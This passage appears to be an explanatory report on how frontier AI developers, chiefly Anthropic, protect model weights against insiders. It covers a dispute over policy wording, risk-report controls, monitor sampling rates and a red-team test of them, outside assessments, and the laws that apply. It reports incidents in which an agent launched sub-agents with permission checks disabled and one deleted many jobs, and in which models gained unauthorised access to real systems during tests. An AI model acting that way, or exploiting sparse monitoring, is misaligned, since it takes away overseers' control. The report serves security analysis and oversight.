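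1. Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at its cloud providers.
2. It sent its weights to many ordinary datacentres run by those providers.
3. A senior executive at a provider could order staff to give such a team unlimited physical access to a server, and could have the access logs altered.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.

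Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He later told Habryka that the May 2025 footnote dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic also said that the scenario was out of scope, because people at a provider who had access to the systems counted as insiders. He cited the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's definition of an insider, which is based on authorised access.

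Habryka replied that nearly everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff and perhaps its contractors. He thought the footnote excluded 50 to 100 people on that reading and 2,000 to 3,000 on Karnofsky's. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the providers had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that the policy referred to access to systems that process weights, which many more people have.

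They also disagreed about how likely such a theft was. Karnofsky did not think these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. Habryka guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three had a capable team, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He did not think Anthropic's decision was especially reckless and mainly wanted the policy to describe it accurately.

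One defender of the providers pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, which is designed so that no Amazon employee can log in to a customer's machine. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found no gap in that claim. The design is a good safeguard against a single corrupt administrator, but a weaker one against Habryka's scenario, in which the provider's own management helps a team tamper with the hardware. The interposer attacks on Intel and AMD processors support his fourth step in general, though nobody has shown that they work on the machines that run Anthropic's models.

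Karnofsky's definition is more useful for security, because a technician who can open the server is dangerous regardless of who employs him. But under it, Anthropic made no promise about a large group of people whom it neither hires nor vets. Habryka was therefore right that readers could easily overestimate the protection, even if Anthropic complied with its policy as written. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

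### From commitments to goals

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version required the company to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

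The recommendations are much stricter than the 2025 standard. Once models can automate AI research, Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should have security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. It also thinks developers should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. The restrictions would have to apply to everyone, including the chief executive.

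Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its own ASL-3 protections. It also wants to collect logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. It calls such targets public goals rather than hard commitments, because a developer that pauses alone may let less careful rivals set the pace. That is a serious argument about pausing, but it applies less well to a rule that nobody, including the chief executive, may copy the weights alone, because such a rule would delay work far less than a pause.

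### The risk reports of 2026

Since the rewrite, Anthropic has had to publish a risk report every three to six months. The February 2026 report has more than 100 pages, of which about two cover the security of model weights. The August report has 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is, summarises ten controls over the weights that the company lists there. They include the two-person rule, outbound limits and hardware keys already described in 2025. Holders of privileged cloud accounts must also reauthenticate every hour, and the system rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations.

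Anthropic added caveats to six of the ten controls but redacted them and did not reveal which six, so the public cannot tell whether the two-person rule has one. Sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods remain out of scope, and Anthropic says that no frontier developer can currently stop them.

The incidents in the August report are more informative than its list of controls. In one, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and the company noticed only because the jobs were gone. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this, because neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents' actions were logged.

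In another incident, in April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes. By then the contractors had been able to use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They could send it questions but did not get its weights, so the separation between using a model and having a copy of it worked.

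The rud.is commentary also gives the rates at which Anthropic's automated monitors check its internal use of AI. One monitor reads 25 per cent of the important actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which models use tools. If an agent in the second group takes 100 harmful actions and the monitor samples each one independently, the chance that it sees at least one is

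1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18.

A METR employee spent three weeks attacking this monitoring system in February and March and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This is one of the few published cases of an outsider directly testing a developer's internal controls.

Outside review of the risk reports is still patchy. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, which is separate from the pages on weight security. Anthropic must commission a full external review if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Reviewers then see nearly everything and publish their conclusions, including whether the redactions were justified. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review of all or part of any report, but that review may be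 private. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report. This makes it harder for the company to mislead the public unnoticed, but it also gives those employees a description of the weak points.

### What changed after the summer

OpenAI isolated model-written code more tightly in direct response to the attack on Hugging Face. That July, Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The tests ran in an outside company's environment that had mistakenly been left connected to the internet.

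Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also reported that it had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and expanded its monitoring of individual machines.

Most of this work began in April, before the incidents became public, when Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. The size of this effort suggests that its 2025 controls had not kept pace with the growth of its clusters and its use of agents. Anthropic does not disclose how many accounts had standing access before or after, so its description could fit a large cut, such as from 500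 to 20, or a small one, such as from 500 to 450.

After the July incidents, Anthropic built a program that detects a model trying to escape from a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check before every test that the environment is sealed. In a follow-up letter, however, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained that the company had not fully answered his questions, including one about which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

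### Outside assessments

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. The grades measure the quality of the documents, so a company with strong security and a vague framework would score badly.

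The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, but found little evidence of how well safeguards work in practice.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in responsibility by combining the published frameworks, reports and laws into a description of a typical developer and asking who carries out each control. The documents were fairly detailed about access checks, isolation and monitoring, but did not identify who writes the access policy that the software enforces. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so 100 small and reasonable exceptions could add up to broad access that nobody approved. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may well have someone responsible for this whom they haven't publicly named.

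*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that frontier companies are broadly at RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) and finds some progress towards SL4 at Anthropic, which allows only approved programs to run on its devices. Anthropic also limits outbound traffic, but this is only partial progress because it enforces the limit in the network, and SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware. The estimate is a judgement from public information by someone who also worked on the risk-reporting guide.

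An SL3 rating is probably too generous where insiders are concerned, because Anthropic explicitly does not claim to stop an employee who can request access to the weights, and stopping such people is a central aim of SL3. A company can have many SL3 controls without reaching SL3. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers are likely to automate AI research before they reach SL5, the top of the scale, unless something changes.

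### Two controls that looked better on paper

The National Security Agency's experience after Edward Snowden's leak shows that an organisation can announce a control without properly applying it. The agency started a programme called Secure the Net to make another such leak harder. The Defense Department's inspector general examined seven of the programme's measures on privileged access and reported in August 2016. A redacted version of the report became public in 2017.

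The NSA had introduced two-person access to its datacentres and machine rooms, but the auditors found server racks that staff had not locked. The agency had added a second login step for administrators but had not extended it to all high-risk users. It had not effectively reduced the number of privileged users, and it could not document the original number because it no longer had the spreadsheet that recorded it. It also had not fully deployed software to monitor those users. The inspector general concluded that the measures had not fully achieved their aim of reducing the insider threat.

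This happened at an intelligence agency with cleared staff, a large budget and a recent scandal that gave it reason to act. Someone reading the NSA's promises in 2013 would have known about the two-person rule but not about the open racks. The audit is ten years old and isn't direct evidence about AI developers, but it suggests that an auditor should start by asking them for a count of privileged accounts before and after any reform.

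Supervision can also fail when everyone follows the procedure. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The engineers could not log in themselves, so they sent instructions to an American "digital escort" with a security clearance, who entered the commands.

Many of the escorts had much less technical skill than the engineers they supervised, and some earned little more than the minimum wage. One escort told ProPublica that they could not really tell whether the engineers' work was malicious. Although two people took part in every action, only the engineer understood it, so the arrangement came close to giving the engineer access under someone else's name. Microsoft said it had further safeguards, including an internal review of requests. Within days it stopped using engineers in China for this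 work. ProPublica did not show that any engineer had abused the system.

A training cluster could easily repeat this mistake. If a vendor's specialist dictates commands to a technician, or a tired engineer approves a change proposed by an AI agent, the log will record two participants and no violation. A tester could check for this weakness by adding a harmless but clearly unauthorised command to the instructions and counting how many escorts refuse to enter it.

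### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". The act sets no minimum standard, so a company could comply with weak controls as long as it described them accurately.

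This makes disputes over wording matter more. If a developer promised in its SB 53 framework to protect weights against insiders, California's attorney general could ask a court to decide whether "insiders" included a cloud provider's technicians. Anthropic addresses the act in a separate document from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so Habryka's argument about the policy would not automatically apply to that document.

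SB 53 has a large gap in its incident-reporting rules. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If an administrator sold a complete copy of a frontier model to a foreign government, the developer would have no duty under this provision to tell California until the theft led to death or injury.

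New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the Californian text, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. The act shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models has the most specific rules on insiders. Signatories must protect against insider threats, including models that try to copy themselves elsewhere or sabotage other work. The code calls for background checks on staff and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or who run the systems that control such access. It also calls for a register of everywhere the weights are stored, and for independent security reviews. Meta refused to sign, but xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

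The US defence act for fiscal 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop physical and computer security requirements for the AI systems it buys, covering insider risk, theft and tampering. In response to ProPublica's report, Congress also banned people in China and certain other countries from working on the Pentagon's cloud systems. These rules apply to developers only through contracts to supply the department. The partnerships under Presidential Memorandum 11 are voluntary.

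On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

| Rule | Who checks | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation; no compulsory audit | Trade secrets and security details, though the company must explain its redactions and keep the full text for five years |
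| New York, RAISE Act | A new state office and the attorney general | Similar details |
| EU code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office, with power to impose fines since August 2026; outside security reviewers | Most of what companies submit to the AI Office |
| US defence act, fiscal 2026 | The Defense Department, through its contracts | No general duty to publish |
| White House accord | An external auditor and a board committee | Nothing compels publication |

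Some of this secrecy is justified, but a regulator could still receive the sensitive details in confidence. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* suggests that companies report how many people hold each level of access, how they vet those people, how often staff break security rules and how they manage insider risk. A regulator could compare two such reports from a few months apart to see whether standing access had fallen.

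The accord's auditors could produce the best evidence if companies let them test controls. They could pick 50 past grants of access to the weights and check each for a valid reason, an independent approver and an expiry time that the system enforced. They could also ask an authorised employee to try to copy a dummy checkpoint on their own. If the auditors just confirm that a company has a written policy, they will learn only what is already on its website.
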